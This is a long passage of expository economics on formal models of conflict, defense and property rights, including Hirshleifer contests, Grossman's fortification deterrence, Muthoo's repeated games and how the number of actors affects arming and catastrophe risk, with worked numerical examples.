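Hirshleifer's steady state is the point at which repeated one-shot fights stop changing anything. Maxwell and Reuveny objected in 2005 that this approach is "not fully dynamic", because the model has no time variable and the stability condition does not come from standard dynamic analysis. Eggert, Itaya and Mino (2010) quote this objection and agree with it in *A Dynamic Model of Conflict and Appropriation*. The round-by-round calculation above answers part of the objection, since with fixed intensities the holdings converge when m is below 1 and diverge when it is above 1. But the steady state leaves out planning. Actors who compare only steady states ignore the gains and losses along the way, so patient and impatient actors behave alike.

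Eggert and colleagues review several later models in which conflict again unfolds over time. Garfinkel (1990) let rivals meet repeatedly and punish each other, which can sustain disarmament. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) made second-period resources depend on first-period winnings, and their rivals arm more heavily because winning more in the first period makes them stronger in the second. Maxwell and Reuveny's own model follows two groups whose populations and shared natural resource both change over time. In its simulations, mild conflict can leave both groups better off than no conflict, because people who are fighting use up the resource more slowly. Hafer (2006) studied a large population in which random pairs contest a parcel of land by holding out until one gives up. Conflict dies out in the long run, but the winners and losers keep changing until then.

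Eggert and colleagues model actors who look ahead but don't rely on threats or binding promises. Each actor splits its time between appropriation and work that builds up a common stock, such as cleared land or knowledge. The stock decays at a steady rate, and at each moment the actors divide its yield according to their appropriation efforts. Each actor's choice depends only on the current size of the stock, and it must be the best reply to the others' strategies whatever that size is.

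In the long run these actors neither disarm nor fight all-out, an outcome that Eggert and colleagues call partial cooperation. They appropriate less when they are more patient, when the stock decays more slowly, and when luck matters more to the result. An earlier version of the paper, Eggert, Itaya and Mino (2008), *A Dynamic Model of Conflict and Cooperation*, has an equilibrium in which appropriation is proportional to the stock. In that equilibrium, with two actors, a decisiveness of 0.3 and a stock that loses a tenth of its value each year, the actors spend 34 percent of their time on appropriation if they discount the future at 2 percent a year, and 46 percent if they discount it at 10 percent.

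The earlier version also had many equilibria, so similar countries could end up with very different incomes and security of property. The 2010 version has only one, so it can't explain those differences in the same way.

Patience therefore matters, which we could not see in Hirshleifer's steady state. But we can learn little about his threshold from the newer model, which assumes that decisiveness is below 1/(N − 1) to guarantee that an equilibrium exists. For two actors, that means below 1. Each actor also has the same fixed amount of time at every moment, so nobody can use today's winnings to field a larger army tomorrow and start the self-reinforcing growth that destroys Hirshleifer's balance.

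### Groups instead of single actors

Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, replaced Hirshleifer's single actors with groups whose members decide individually. Contrary to Hirshleifer, he found that the mix of fighting and production stays stable even when decisiveness is above 1 and each member needs a high income. The equilibrium gradually becomes easier to upset as decisiveness between groups rises, rather than breaking down abruptly at a threshold.

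The difference comes from the collective action problem, the tendency of members to leave a shared task to others. In the group model that Hausken published a year earlier, members' efforts add up to the group's fighting strength, so each is tempted to let the rest fight. In Hirshleifer's setting, suppose two groups of ten split their land evenly among their members, and each member keeps what he produces. A member who fights more uses his own resources but gets only a tenth of the land that his effort wins. At m = 0.8, each member then puts 17 percent of his resources into fighting, compared with 67 percent for each of two single actors.

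Free riding therefore makes anarchy more productive, but it less clearly protects a balance in which groups keep what they conquer. In the ten-member example, if both groups hold their intensities fixed, a group with more land still fields more arms, and its lead grows when m is above 1. With m above 1, the balance is stable only if members respond in a way that offsets the lead, for instance by lowering their intensity once their group is ahead.

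Hausken's other results don't fit the usual picture of a balance of power. The equilibrium is easier to upset when groups are equal in size, when they differ in fighting efficiency, or when fighting is costly. Yet costly fighting also increases the number of groups that can coexist. High decisiveness reduces that number, as it does in Hirshleifer's model.

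## When defense makes attack not worth trying

In the models so far, an actor uses the same arms to attack and to defend. But many real defenses, such as walls and locks, only protect their owner, so they give the neighbors no reason to arm in return. Grossman and Kim's *Swords or Plowshares?* separates weapons from defenses of this kind, and it calls the outcome in which nobody makes weapons a nonaggressive equilibrium.

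Whether such an equilibrium exists depends partly on who moves first. *The Creation of Effective Property Rights* (Grossman 2001) begins with two sides that choose weapons and fortifications at the same time. Each has a claim to an equal amount of resources, and a side that spends h on defense against an attack of g keeps the fraction h/(h + θg) of its claim. The effectiveness of attack, θ, is below 1, so an hour of attack achieves less than an hour of defense. θ depends on law and custom as well as technology, since a recognized title makes a claim easier to defend.

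Each side ends up spending as much time on attack as on defense and keeps 1/(1 + θ) of its claim. At θ = 0.2, each side keeps 83 percent of its own claim and takes 17 percent of the other's, so both finish with the resources they started with. If resources and labor matter equally in production, each has then spent 22 percent of its time on attack and defense combined.

Peace fails here because neither side can react to the other. If the neighbor made no weapons, a side would build no fortifications, and the neighbor could then take everything with very few weapons. The outcome changes if a side builds its fortifications first, where the neighbor can see them, and cannot take them down.

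### One defender and one raider

A model with one defender and one raider shows the mechanism. It simplifies the models in the literature and does not itself appear there. The closest published model is in Grossman and Kim (1996), *Predation and production*, where a potential predator can live by raiding, by its own production or by both.

The defender has E units of resources, puts H into fortifications and turns the rest into E − H units of butter. The raider sees H and then chooses its weapons, G. For each unit of weapons, it gives up one unit of butter that it could have made at home. The defender keeps the fraction H/(H + θG) of its butter, and the raider takes the rest.

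The raider's first unit of weapons wins a share of about θ/H, which is worth θ(E − H)/H. The unit costs 1, so raiding does not pay if

H ≥ θ(E − H)

When decisiveness is 1 or lower, each additional unit a raider puts into an attack brings in less than the first, so a raider that cannot profit from a small attack cannot profit from a larger one. The defender can therefore deter a raider many times its size without matching the raider's resources. This can fail when decisiveness is above 1, because a large attack can then be profitable even when a small one is not.

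The smallest fortifications that deter the raider take θE/(1 + θ) and leave the defender with E/(1 + θ). If the defender puts a smaller amount H into fortifications and accepts raids, the raider's best reply leaves it with the square root of H(E − H)/θ, which is largest when H is half of E. If θ is at most 1, full deterrence takes no more than half of E, so the defender gains by adding fortifications until the raids stop. If θ is above 1, full deterrence takes more than half of E, so the defender does better to stop at half and keep E/(2√θ).

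| Attack effectiveness θ | Fortifications | Raider's weapons | Defender keeps | Raider's gain after paying for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17 | 0 | 83 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 12.5 | 25 | 12.5 |

These figures are for E = 100. At θ = 4, full deterrence would take 80 units of fortifications and leave the defender only 20, so the defender tolerates the raids and keeps 25. The change at θ = 1 is gradual. Just above that point the raids are small, and the defender is barely worse off than at θ = 1. In Hirshleifer's struggle over land, by contrast, a collapse follows when decisiveness passes 1.

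The defender's gain falls steadily as θ rises, but the two sides' combined gain falls from 83 at θ = 0.2 to 37.5 at θ = 4 and then rises to 45.5 at θ = 100, because a raider with such effective weapons hardly needs to buy any. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* reports a similar U shape for two states that choose their arms and then decide whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a strong advantage, because a small arms burden is then enough to deter attack.

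The raider's other options matter as much as its weapons. If it could make only half a unit of butter from each unit of resources, it would give up half as much butter by raiding, which would have the same effect on the defender as doubling θ. At θ = 0.2 the defender would then need 29 units of fortifications instead of 17. In Grossman and Kim (1996), *Inequality, Predation and Welfare*, well-off producers sometimes prefer to tolerate raids by the poor. This happens when the poor are few, because the losses are small, or when the wealth gap is wide, because the poor gain so little from honest work that deterring them takes too many resources.

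Grossman also considers a fixed cost of mounting any attack. Without fortifications, this cost would have to be very large to deter a raider, who could otherwise take all 100 units. A small fixed cost helps a good deal when combined with fortifications. At θ = 0.2, a fixed cost of 10 cuts the fortifications that the defender needs from 17 units to about 8. Law or custom can also protect a claim without any effort by its owner. If that protection is worth 20 units of fortifications at θ = 0.2, the defender doesn't need to build any.

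Grossman thinks deterrence explains why most people lock their doors and few become burglars, and why most borders are peaceful most of the time. He acknowledges that his evidence is casual observation. The other explanations he lists, including repeated dealings between neighbors, could also account for peaceful borders.

### The cost of secure property

Even when nobody attacks, a defender does not produce as it would if its property were safe. Kolmar points out in *Perfectly secure property rights and production inefficiencies in Tullock contests* that the defender builds just enough defenses to keep the raider away, so producing more without adding to them would make raiding worthwhile. In the simplified version of the model, each extra unit of butter requires θ extra units of fortifications. A defender that receives one more unit of resources therefore gets only 1/(1 + θ) of a unit more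 butter, so the need for fortifications acts like a tax on output.

Kolmar finds that if the two sides can choose who moves first, the side less effective in the contest moves first, and both prefer this order. When defense has the advantage, that side is the raider, so perfectly secure property never emerges even though it is possible. The same happens in the simplified version. At θ = 0.2, a raider that moves first buys only 3.5 units of weapons. The defender responds with 7.7 units of fortifications, loses 7.7 units of butter and keeps 84.5, slightly more than the 83.3 it keeps under full deterrence, while the raider gains 4.2 instead of nothing.

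A little predation can leave everyone better off than none, but only if the raider can fix the size of its force in advance and not add to it later. That commitment is harder to arrange than a wall, which stays in place once built, so fortified peace seems more likely where raiders can recruit quickly.

### Unarmed peace between two rivals

With the ratio form, a side that has no defenses loses everything to any armed opponent, so peace requires somebody to put resources into defense. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, finds that two agents who meet only once, with no property rights, need not be in conflict, and that cooperation is compatible with one agent dominating the other. The difference form with pooled output gives a simple example of each result.

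Two equal sides have R units of resources each, and all their butter goes into one pot. If neither has arms, each expects half of the pot, or R. One unit of arms raises a side's chance of winning by about k/4, and the pot is 2R, so the gain is kR/2. The unit costs one unit of butter, half of which would have gone to the rival anyway, so the expected cost is 1/2. Neither side arms if

kR ≤ 1

This limit is half as high as it would be for an outside prize of the same size, because pooling means a side gives up less by arming. At the limit, a side that put all its resources into arms against an unarmed rival would win 73 percent of the time, so unarmed peace holds only where such an attack would fail more than a quarter of the time.

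When kR is above 1, both sides arm until another unit of arms would bring no net gain. In equilibrium, each side makes exactly 1/k units of butter, however rich it is, and puts the rest of its resources into arms. With k = 0.01, if two sides have 100 units each, each side makes 100 units of butter and no arms. If they have 400 units each, each side makes 100 units of butter and 300 units of arms. The share of resources that goes into arms therefore rises toward 100 percent as the sides grow richer, whereas it stayed constant in the guns-and-butter model with the ratio form.

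Whether peace lasts as both sides grow depends on the kind of growth. The table starts from R = 80 and k = 0.01, and each change applies to both sides.

| Change | kR | Arms, each side | Butter, each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0 | 80 |
| Each unit of resources makes twice as much butter | 0.8 | 0 | 160 |
| Resources double | 1.6 | 60 | 100 |
| Each unit of arms counts double | 1.6 | 30 | 50 |

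Better butter-making raises the prize and the amount of butter given up to make arms by the same factor, so the peace holds. Extra resources, which can become arms as well as butter, end the peace, and each side gains only 20 units from them instead of 80. Better weapons also end the peace, and they make both sides poorer.

The peace is less secure when only one side becomes more productive. Suppose side 1 doubles the butter it makes per unit of resources and side 2 does not. The pot grows from 160 to 240, while side 2 still gives up one unit of butter for each unit of arms. Side 2 then makes about 19 units of arms. Side 1 makes none, since it would give up two units of butter for each. Side 2 now expects 121 units of butter, 1 more than if neither had armed, and side 1 expects 100, which is 20 fewer. Side 2 takes the larger share without resistance, which is one way for cooperation and domination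 to occur together.

All of this uses the harsh assumption that everything is contested. If only half of each side's butter is contested, the limit on kR rises from 1 to 3, and if only a tenth is, it rises to 19. For modern states, the share contested probably matters more than the shape of the contest. A country that turned its whole economy to war would surely win more than 73 percent of the time against a similar country with no army. If such a neighbor stays safe, it is more likely because conquest yields little than because it would often fail.

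### When war must be declared

When output is pooled, peace is no different from war, since the sides divide the pool by force either way. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's 2021 model, each side keeps all its own output unless one declares war. War destroys part of their combined output. Each side keeps a secure share of what survives, and the winner takes the rest. The contest follows the ratio form with m = 1, so each side's chance of winning equals its share of total arms. The sides choose their arms and whether to declare war at the same time.

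Suppose two sides each have 100 units of resources. Half of each side's output is secure, the other half is contested, and war destroys 10 percent of everything. If both stay at peace and unarmed, each has 100. If one side secretly buys a few weapons and declares war, it is certain to win. It then has 45 units of its own secure output and all 90 remaining units of contested output, for a total of 135. If both expect war, each puts 25 units into arms and can expect 67.5. Both do better in peace than in war, but each would gain by breaking the peace, so war is the only equilibrium in pure strategies (those without random choices).

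War is in fact always an equilibrium in this model, since the best reply to a rival that is arming and attacking is to do the same. Peace can be a second equilibrium, and Garfinkel and Syropoulos assume that the sides talk beforehand and settle on it when it is available. It is available if neither side gains from a surprise attack. Let σ be the secure share of output and b the share of all output that survives a war. A side has no reason to attack if its share of the two sides' total resources is at least

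b(1 − σ)/(1 − bσ)

Both sides must meet this test, so peace is impossible when the formula gives more than one half. The poorer side is the one that might fail it, because it has less to lose and more to gain.

| | War destroys 10% of output | War destroys 50% of output |
|---|---|---|
| Half of output secure | Peace impossible | Poorer side needs at least 33% of resources |
| 90% of output secure | Poorer side needs at least 47% | Poorer side needs at least 9% |

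Peace is easier to sustain when output is more secure and when war is more destructive. If war destroys nothing, b is 1 and the formula gives a threshold of 1, so no division of resources supports peace. The full model allows war to damage contested output more than secure output, which also lowers the threshold.

The richer side can sometimes prevent war by giving the poorer side resources beforehand, without any promise in return. Suppose half of output is secure, war destroys half of everything, and the sides have 160 and 40 units. The poorer side would gain from a surprise attack, which would leave it with 60. If the richer side hands over 27 units, the poorer side has a third of the total and no longer gains from attacking. The richer side keeps 133, compared with about 53 if they fight.

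A gift cannot help if even an equal division would not support peace, because whichever side is poorer after the gift, or both sides, would still attack. The richer side may also refuse to give if war is fairly mild and the poorer side has almost nothing, because it would lose less by fighting than by making the gift. Better security of output can therefore make gifts less useful. It lowers the gift required for peace, but it also makes war less harmful to the richer side.

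Trade gives both sides another reason to stay at peace. When each side makes a different good and war stops their trade, unarmed peace can survive even if war destroys nothing. But trade alone is not enough, because even with the largest gains from trade in the model, unarmed peace requires at least three quarters of output to be out of an attacker's reach.

### Meeting again and again

In the models so far, each pair meets only once. Muthoo (2002), in *A Model of the Origins of Basic Property Rights*, has two players meet every period. Each decides how long to work, sees what the other has produced, and then decides whether to fight for it. If they fight, either one player wins and takes the other's output, or neither wins and both keep their own. Fighting destroys nothing and needs no weapons, but players work less when they may lose what they produce.

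Property rights can then enforce themselves. Both players work fully and leave each other's output alone, and if either deviates, both permanently return to behaving as they would without property rights. Two equal players would not fight even then, since neither expects to gain from it, but the fear of a fight would make them work less. Suppose, for example, that output grows with the square root of hours worked, the value of free time grows with the square root of free hours, and each player wins a fight 40 percent of the time. With secure property, each player produces 71 units and gets a total value of 141 from output and free time. Without it, each produces 51 units and gets a total value of 137. Secure property lasts if each player values next period's payoff at least 45 percent as much as this period's.

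Unequal strength can remove the stronger player's reason to agree to property rights. If one player wins 40 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, the stronger one gets 155 without property rights and 141 with them. The threat of going back to life without them therefore cannot restrain it, however patient it is. Extremely patient players could still sustain secure property, but only with a harsher threat, such as the rival stopping work altogether. Because the stronger player would lose from secure property, Muthoo rejects the common view that life without property rights is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everybody would gain from establishing them.

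The weaker player can persuade the stronger one to accept secure property again by handing over part of its output in every period, because the total is still larger when property is secure. If both value the next period at 90 percent of the present one, any payment between 20 and 26 percent of the weaker player's output can sustain this arrangement. Property is secure in the sense that nobody fights and both work fully, although the payment might be called protection money.

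Muthoo also finds that extra strength makes a weak player more willing to fight but can make a strong one less willing, because its rival expects to lose so much that it works very little, leaving little to steal. A gain in productivity makes a player more willing to respect property and its rival less willing, since there is now more for the rival to take.

### Hidden strength and surprise

All these results assume that the sides know each other's capabilities, and the deterrence results also assume that fortifications are in place before anyone can attack. In the simplified version, a defender that underestimates θ can build too little to prevent a raid. Suppose it builds 17 units of fortifications because it believes θ is 0.2, but the true value is 0.4. The raider then buys 17 units of weapons and takes 29 percent of the defender's 83 units of butter, leaving the defender with 59. If the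 defender had known the true value, it would have built 29 units, faced no raid and kept 71 units of butter.

A surprise strike that disables half of the fortifications has the same effect as doubling θ. The defender could protect itself by building 29 units from the start, but it would give up 12 units of butter even if the strike never came. If no plausible amount of fortification would survive the first strike, fortifications no longer deter attack.

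In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, a side can arm secretly and attack an unarmed rival by surprise, but both sides know exactly how much the other has and how destructive war would be. Their extension with weapons left over from earlier years makes peace easier to sustain when war is destructive, because a few new weapons no longer guarantee victory. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, considers two equal states that accumulate arms over many periods. In one type of equilibrium, they build until a sudden one-period "break out" no longer gives enough advantage to justify an attack. This peace depends on both states being armed, and each needs to know roughly how fast the other could build more weapons.

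Muthoo's players see each other's output before they decide whether to fight, and he leaves open whether hidden output would make secure property less likely. In his model, the loser of a fight loses one period's output but keeps its ability to work and fight, so it can punish the winner in every later period. A first strike that removed the rival permanently would also remove that punishment, and then even a very patient player might attack.

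## What changes as the number of actors grows

Most of the examples so far have two sides. In the models, a hundred sides are worse than two in some cases but not in others, depending mainly on what the actors fight over. People who worry about dispersed capability usually expect a hundred to be worse, since each side has more rivals to fear and there are more chances for a fight to start.

### What the actors fight over

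The table shows how much N equal actors spend on arms under the ratio form with m = 0.5. The first row gives their total spending as a share of the prize, and the other two give it as a share of their resources.

| What the actors fight over | 2 actors | 10 actors | 100 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed outside prize | 25% | 45% | 49.5% |
| All their output, pooled | 33% | 82% | 98% |
| The land they live on | 33% | 47% | 50% |

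A fixed prize, such as a monopoly license, has a value that doesn't depend on how many people want it. *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies* (Cornes and Hartley, 2001) shows that when m is below 1, identical contestants spend m(N − 1)/N of the prize in total. The total rises with N, but each contestant spends less. If the prize is worth 100, m is 0.5 and each actor also has 100 units of its own resources, arms take 12.5 percent of the actors' resources when there are two of them, 4.5 percent when there are ten and about 0.5 percent when there are a hundred, so in this case the economy becomes more peaceful as the number of actors grows.

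Pooled output gives the opposite result. In the guns-and-butter model with two sides, each side arms until G equals m times its rival's chance of winning times the pot. With N equal actors, the chance that somebody else wins is (N − 1)/N and the pot is N(R − G), so the condition becomes

G = m(N − 1)(R − G)

Solving for G gives the share of resources that each actor puts into arms:

G/R = m(N − 1)/(1 + m(N − 1))

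This share approaches 100 percent as N grows, for any m above zero. An actor that makes one less unit of butter expects to lose only 1/N of a unit, because it expects others to take the rest. The total it could win also grows with each added actor. With a hundred actors, each expects to keep only 1 percent of the butter it makes, so actors produce very little.

Newcomers therefore add very little output. If each actor has 100 units of resources and m = 0.5, two actors make 133 units of butter in total, ten make 182 and a hundred make 198. The total never exceeds R/m, which is 200 here. At m = 1, it is 100 for any number of actors.

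In Hirshleifer's struggle over land, the share spent on fighting levels off at m, which is 50 percent here, as the number of actors grows. An actor that moves a worker from the field to the army still loses all of that worker's harvest, because nobody else has a claim to it.

The runaway result needs every unit of output to be up for grabs. Suppose instead that only a fraction s of each actor's butter goes into the pot. Extending the calculation above to this case (the extension is new and does not come from a published paper) gives

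G/(R − G) = ms(N − 1)/(N(1 − s) + s)

With m = 0.5 and a tenth of output in the pot, arms take 2.6 percent of resources with two actors, 4.7 percent with ten and 5.2 percent with a hundred. With half of output in the pot, the share stays below a third however many actors there are. An actor sure of keeping 90 percent of its product loses at least 0.9 units of butter for each unit it moves into arms, no matter how many rivals it has. When there are many actors, the share spent on arms therefore depends far more on the security of property than on the exact number of actors.

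Each actor's losses can still be severe when the prize is fixed. At m = 1, Hausken finds that each actor's payoff falls in proportion to 1/N when output is pooled and to 1/N² when the prize is fixed. Ten actors competing for a fixed prize of 100 would each have a net gain of 1. Payoffs fall more slowly with pooled output because each new actor adds to the pool as well as competing for it.

### Who joins the fight

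The ceiling of one half in the first row of the table comes from a detail of the formula. When m is below 1, the first tiny amount of effort is extremely effective, so every contestant spends something, however many rivals it has. Cornes and Hartley find this economically implausible and show that if the first unit of effort has only a limited effect, total spending approaches the whole prize as N grows, even when returns to effort diminish.

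They also show that many contestants may stay out. At m = 1, suppose some actors are only 80 percent as effective at fighting as the rest. Five of the stronger actors are enough to make it pointless for any of the weaker ones to spend anything, so a world with a thousand potential contestants could have only five active ones.

When m is above 1, at most m/(m − 1) contestants can be active in an equilibrium without random choices. At m = 1.5, with identical contestants, either two or three of them fight, however many there are in total. If two fight, their combined spending equals 75 percent of the prize's value, and if three fight, it equals the full value. The model does not determine which contestants fight, so when they differ, the active ones may even be the least effective. When m is above 2, no equilibrium without random choices exists.

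The difference form also leads some players to fight and others to stay out. Ewerhart and Sun (2024), in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, find that at most one player spends anything when luck has a large or moderate influence on the outcome. *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) covers the case in which luck matters very little. Each player then either never spends anything or sometimes spends nearly as much as the prize is worth to the player who values it second most. Even identical players can end up in different groups. The number of actors who could fight can therefore be a misleading measure of how dangerous a world is.

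### Factions and the inverted U

The number of actors can also change what the prize is worth. Bueno de Mesquita's *Factional Conflict and Territorial Rents* (2015) models armed groups that hold territory to sell something there, as drug gangs do on street corners. As these groups splinter, violence in the model rises slightly and then falls slightly, whereas journalists and officials often say that splintering increases violence.

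In one model, six territories lie around a circle, with customers spread evenly between them. One territory, chosen at random, becomes vulnerable. Its owner and the neighboring factions each choose how much to spend on fighting, and the one that spends most wins (a contest of unlimited decisiveness). The factions then set prices, and customers buy wherever the price plus the cost of travel is lowest. A faction that holds several neighboring territories can charge more because its customers have to travel further to reach a competitor.

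Bueno de Mesquita compares two factions with three territories each, three factions with two each, and six with one each. Violence and profits in the table are multiples of the number of customers times the cost of travel.

| | 2 factions | 3 factions | 6 factions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a fight breaks out | 50% | 73% | 100% |
| Average violence when there is a fight | 0.059 | 0.042 | 0.030 |
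| Average violence overall | 0.0296 | 0.0311 | 0.0300 |
| Combined profits before fighting costs | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Fights become less intense with more factions because competition lowers prices, which makes each territory less valuable. But they become more frequent. With two factions, a third of the territories lie inside a faction's own holdings, where no rival can reach them. Also, a faction with much less to gain than its rival often gives up without a fight because it would probably be outspent. With six factions, the owner of the vulnerable territory always gives it up, but the two neighboring factions have equal stakes and always fight over it.

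Three factions produce about 5 percent more violence than two and about 3 percent more than six, so the curve is almost flat. The inverted U also depends on including safe territories. If only territories on a border are counted, violence falls as factions multiply, from 0.044 with two to 0.031 with three and 0.030 with six. Three points from one map are weak support for any general rule about the number of factions. The model also compares settled arrangements, while the fighting that Bueno de Mesquita describes in the Mexican state of Michoacán in 2009 happened as Los Zetas was breaking away from the Gulf Cartel. The split itself may cause violence that neither arrangement would have once settled.

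Violence rises from about 6 percent of the factions' combined profits when there are two factions to 9 percent with three and 18 percent with six. For people who live on these streets, the total amount of violence matters more than this share. The Pearson Institute's *Factional Conflict and Territorial Rents*, a summary for general readers, adds that a policy that changes the number of gangs could raise or lower violence, depending on how many there are to begin with.

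The link between group size and conflict also depends on the type of prize. Mayoral and Ray (2022) find that larger groups are associated with conflict over something the whole group enjoys together, but that the pattern is different when members have to divide the prize. Official status for a language is worth as much to each speaker in a group of a million as in a group of a thousand, while an oil field is worth much less per person in the larger group.

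### Unarmed peace among three or more

Under the difference form, two equal sides with pooled output can both stay unarmed if kR is at most 1. The extension to N actors below is also a new, unpublished calculation.

If nobody has arms, each of N actors has a 1/N chance at a pot of NR. One unit of arms raises an actor's chance by about k(N − 1)/N², which is worth kR(N − 1)/N. The unit costs one unit of butter, but the actor would have enjoyed only 1/N of that butter on average. Nobody arms, therefore, if

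kR ≤ 1/(N − 1)

The limit is 1 for two actors, one half for three and one ninth for ten. It shrinks because, as the number of actors grows, each one keeps a smaller share of what it produces and there is more total output to fight over. Arms absorb a growing share of resources under the ratio form for the same reason.

Suppose each actor has 80 units of resources and k is 0.01, so kR is 0.8. Two actors stay unarmed and make 80 units of butter each. If a third joins, the limit on kR falls below 0.8 and peace breaks down. Each of the three then makes 30 units of arms and 50 of butter. Total butter output falls from 160 to 150 units, even though the third actor adds 80 units of resources. With ten actors, each makes 69 units of arms and 11 of butter.

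Newcomers don't threaten the peace in this way when the prize comes from outside. In Hirshleifer's example, where k is 0.04, two actors stay unarmed for prizes up to 100. By the same calculation, the limit is about 103 for three actors, 127 for ten and 188 for a hundred. An actor in a large unarmed group has a small chance of winning, and a few arms hardly improve it. It would need a large arsenal to get a good chance, and only a large prize would justify one. Having many actors therefore makes unarmed peace slightly easier to keep when they compete for a fixed prize, but much harder when they compete for one another's output.

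### One wall against many raiders

Fortifications have an advantage over arms when there are many opponents, because the same wall can obstruct all of them. Suppose the defender from the two-actor model, who divides 100 units between butter and fortifications, faces several raiders. Each raider decides separately how much to spend on weapons, and they share the loot in proportion to their weapons. This version is also a new extension that does not come from the literature.

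If θ is 0.2, adding raiders changes nothing. Fortifications of 17 units make the first weapon unprofitable for a single raider, and therefore for each of a thousand raiders, so the defender keeps 83 units either way.

When attack is more effective than defense, extra raiders do matter. At θ = 4, a defender facing one raider does best to tolerate some raiding, but each additional raider makes tolerating it less attractive.

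| Number of raiders, θ = 4 | Fortifications | All raiders' weapons | Defender keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 2 | 71 | 7 | 20.7 |
| 3 | 77 | 3 | 20.1 |
| 4 or more | 80 | 0 | 20 |

A single raider holds back because each extra weapon lowers the return on the ones it already has. Competing raiders ignore the losses they cause each other and keep adding weapons until raiding brings almost no profit. If the defender still built only 50 units of fortifications, many raiders would leave it with 12.5 units of butter, compared with 25 against a single raider. The defender therefore does better to build enough to stop raids altogether once there are at least θ raiders, so four raiders are enough when θ = 4.

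The result is peace, but the defender spends 80 of its 100 units on walls. With four raiders, the defender keeps 5 units less than it did with one, and the raiders gain nothing. Everyone is poorer, although an observer who counted only attacks would conclude that the world had become safer.

All this assumes that one set of fortifications works against every raider. If each raider comes by a different route that needs its own wall, the resources needed for deterrence multiply. At θ = 0.2, a defender keeps 83 units if it deters raiders on one route, 33 on ten routes, and about 5 on a hundred. A company whose computers have many separate weak points is probably closer to the case with many routes, unless a single measure can close most of them.

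### Harm that one actor can do alone

So far, actors have fought only when they expected to gain. Some harms don't need a contest at all, because one actor could cause them by accident, by misjudgment or out of malice. If each of N actors has a chance q of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is one in a thousand, the yearly risk is 1 percent for ten actors, 9.5 percent for a hundred and 63 percent for a thousand. Adding years raises the risk in the same way as adding actors, so a hundred actors also face a 63 percent risk over ten years. To keep the yearly risk at 9.5 percent with a thousand actors, q would have to fall to one in ten thousand.

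The formula assumes that actors' risks are independent, which is rarely exactly true. Actors may all use the same equipment or rely on the same mistaken theory, so their risks tend to be high or low together. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a technology is harmless in everyone's hands, and a 50 percent chance that each actor's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe is two in a thousand. The average risk per actor is still one in a thousand, but with a thousand actors the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is 43 percent, compared with 63 percent if the risks were independent. With a hundred actors, it is 9.1 percent instead of 9.5. Shared causes therefore lower the chance of at least one catastrophe, mostly when that chance is already high. Imitation and retaliation don't change it, because they happen only after the first catastrophe, but they can make the total damage much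 worse.

Giving everyone the same q is a bigger simplification. If one reckless actor with a risk of 5 percent joins the hundred careful ones, the total risk rises from 9.5 to 14 percent, about as much as if fifty more careful actors had joined. The risk q may also depend on N, falling as N grows if actors can watch and restrain each other, or rising if they race each other and become more careless. The formula applies only if neither effect is strong.

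The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is an extreme version of this concern. It holds that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

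Bostrom's simplest case is "easy nukes", a weapon so destructive and so easy to make that a few people willing to use it could cause a catastrophe. If eight billion people could each make one, and each had a one in a billion chance of using it in a given year, somebody would almost certainly do so that year. Because Bostrom's most dangerous actors don't care about profit, defenses would have to physically stop an attack, not just make it unprofitable.

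The hypothesis is conditional, and nobody has shown that such a technology lies ahead. Past weapons of mass destruction have needed rare materials, large teams or both, so few actors could make them. The danger depends partly on whether individuals will gain destructive power before defenses against it are available. Bostrom argues that leaving the default condition would take much stronger preventive policing and global governance, but authorities with that much power could do terrible harm themselves. Reducing N lowers the chance that somebody causes a catastrophe, but it may raise q for whoever is left in charge.

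### Who pays for common defense

Protection against such harms is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it. Suppose a hundred actors would each lose 100 units in a catastrophe, and a safety measure that costs 5 units would lower its probability by a tenth of a percentage point. On average, the measure saves its buyer 0.1 units and the whole group 10, so the group gains from it but no single actor would buy it. With a thousand actors, it would save the group 100 units and the buyer still only 0.1. An actor with a very large stake may pay for everyone's protection, so underfunding is worst when both power and stakes are spread thinly across many actors.

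Boyce and Bruner (2009), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, study common defense among N people who also steal from each other. Each person divides a fixed endowment among growing corn, buying guns and contributing to shared security. People can also live off the endowment directly by hunting and gathering, which leaves nothing to steal. Guns protect the owner's corn and help take other people's, while shared security protects everyone's corn from theft.

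In equilibrium, nobody contributes to shared security. A contribution increases the share of corn that the contributor keeps, but it reduces what he can steal from the others by the same amount, so he would gain nothing from it even if it were free. This is worse than the usual free-rider problem, in which people contribute something, though too little.

More people can still mean less fighting in this model, because people can switch from growing corn to hunting. Suppose each person has 100 units to spend, natural barriers such as rivers protect corn as well as 25 guns would, and a unit spent on corn yields five times as much as a unit spent on hunting. With four people, each spends 69 units on guns and 31 on corn, and consumes 156. With ten people, each spends only 20 units on guns and 5 on corn, lives mostly by hunting, and consumes 100. Fighting falls by more than two thirds, but everyone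 is worse off. With ten people, corn would have to be at least eight times as productive as hunting before anyone would give up hunting entirely.

In Boyce and Bruner's model, people can reduce conflict voluntarily if they commit their contributions to shared security before they buy guns. Each person then has a reason to contribute, because better security will lead the others to buy fewer guns. This works only when production is valuable enough relative to the number of people, because free-riding gets worse as the group grows. A king who taxes everyone can end conflict completely, and at a lower level of productivity than a large voluntary group needs, but he may keep the gains for himself.

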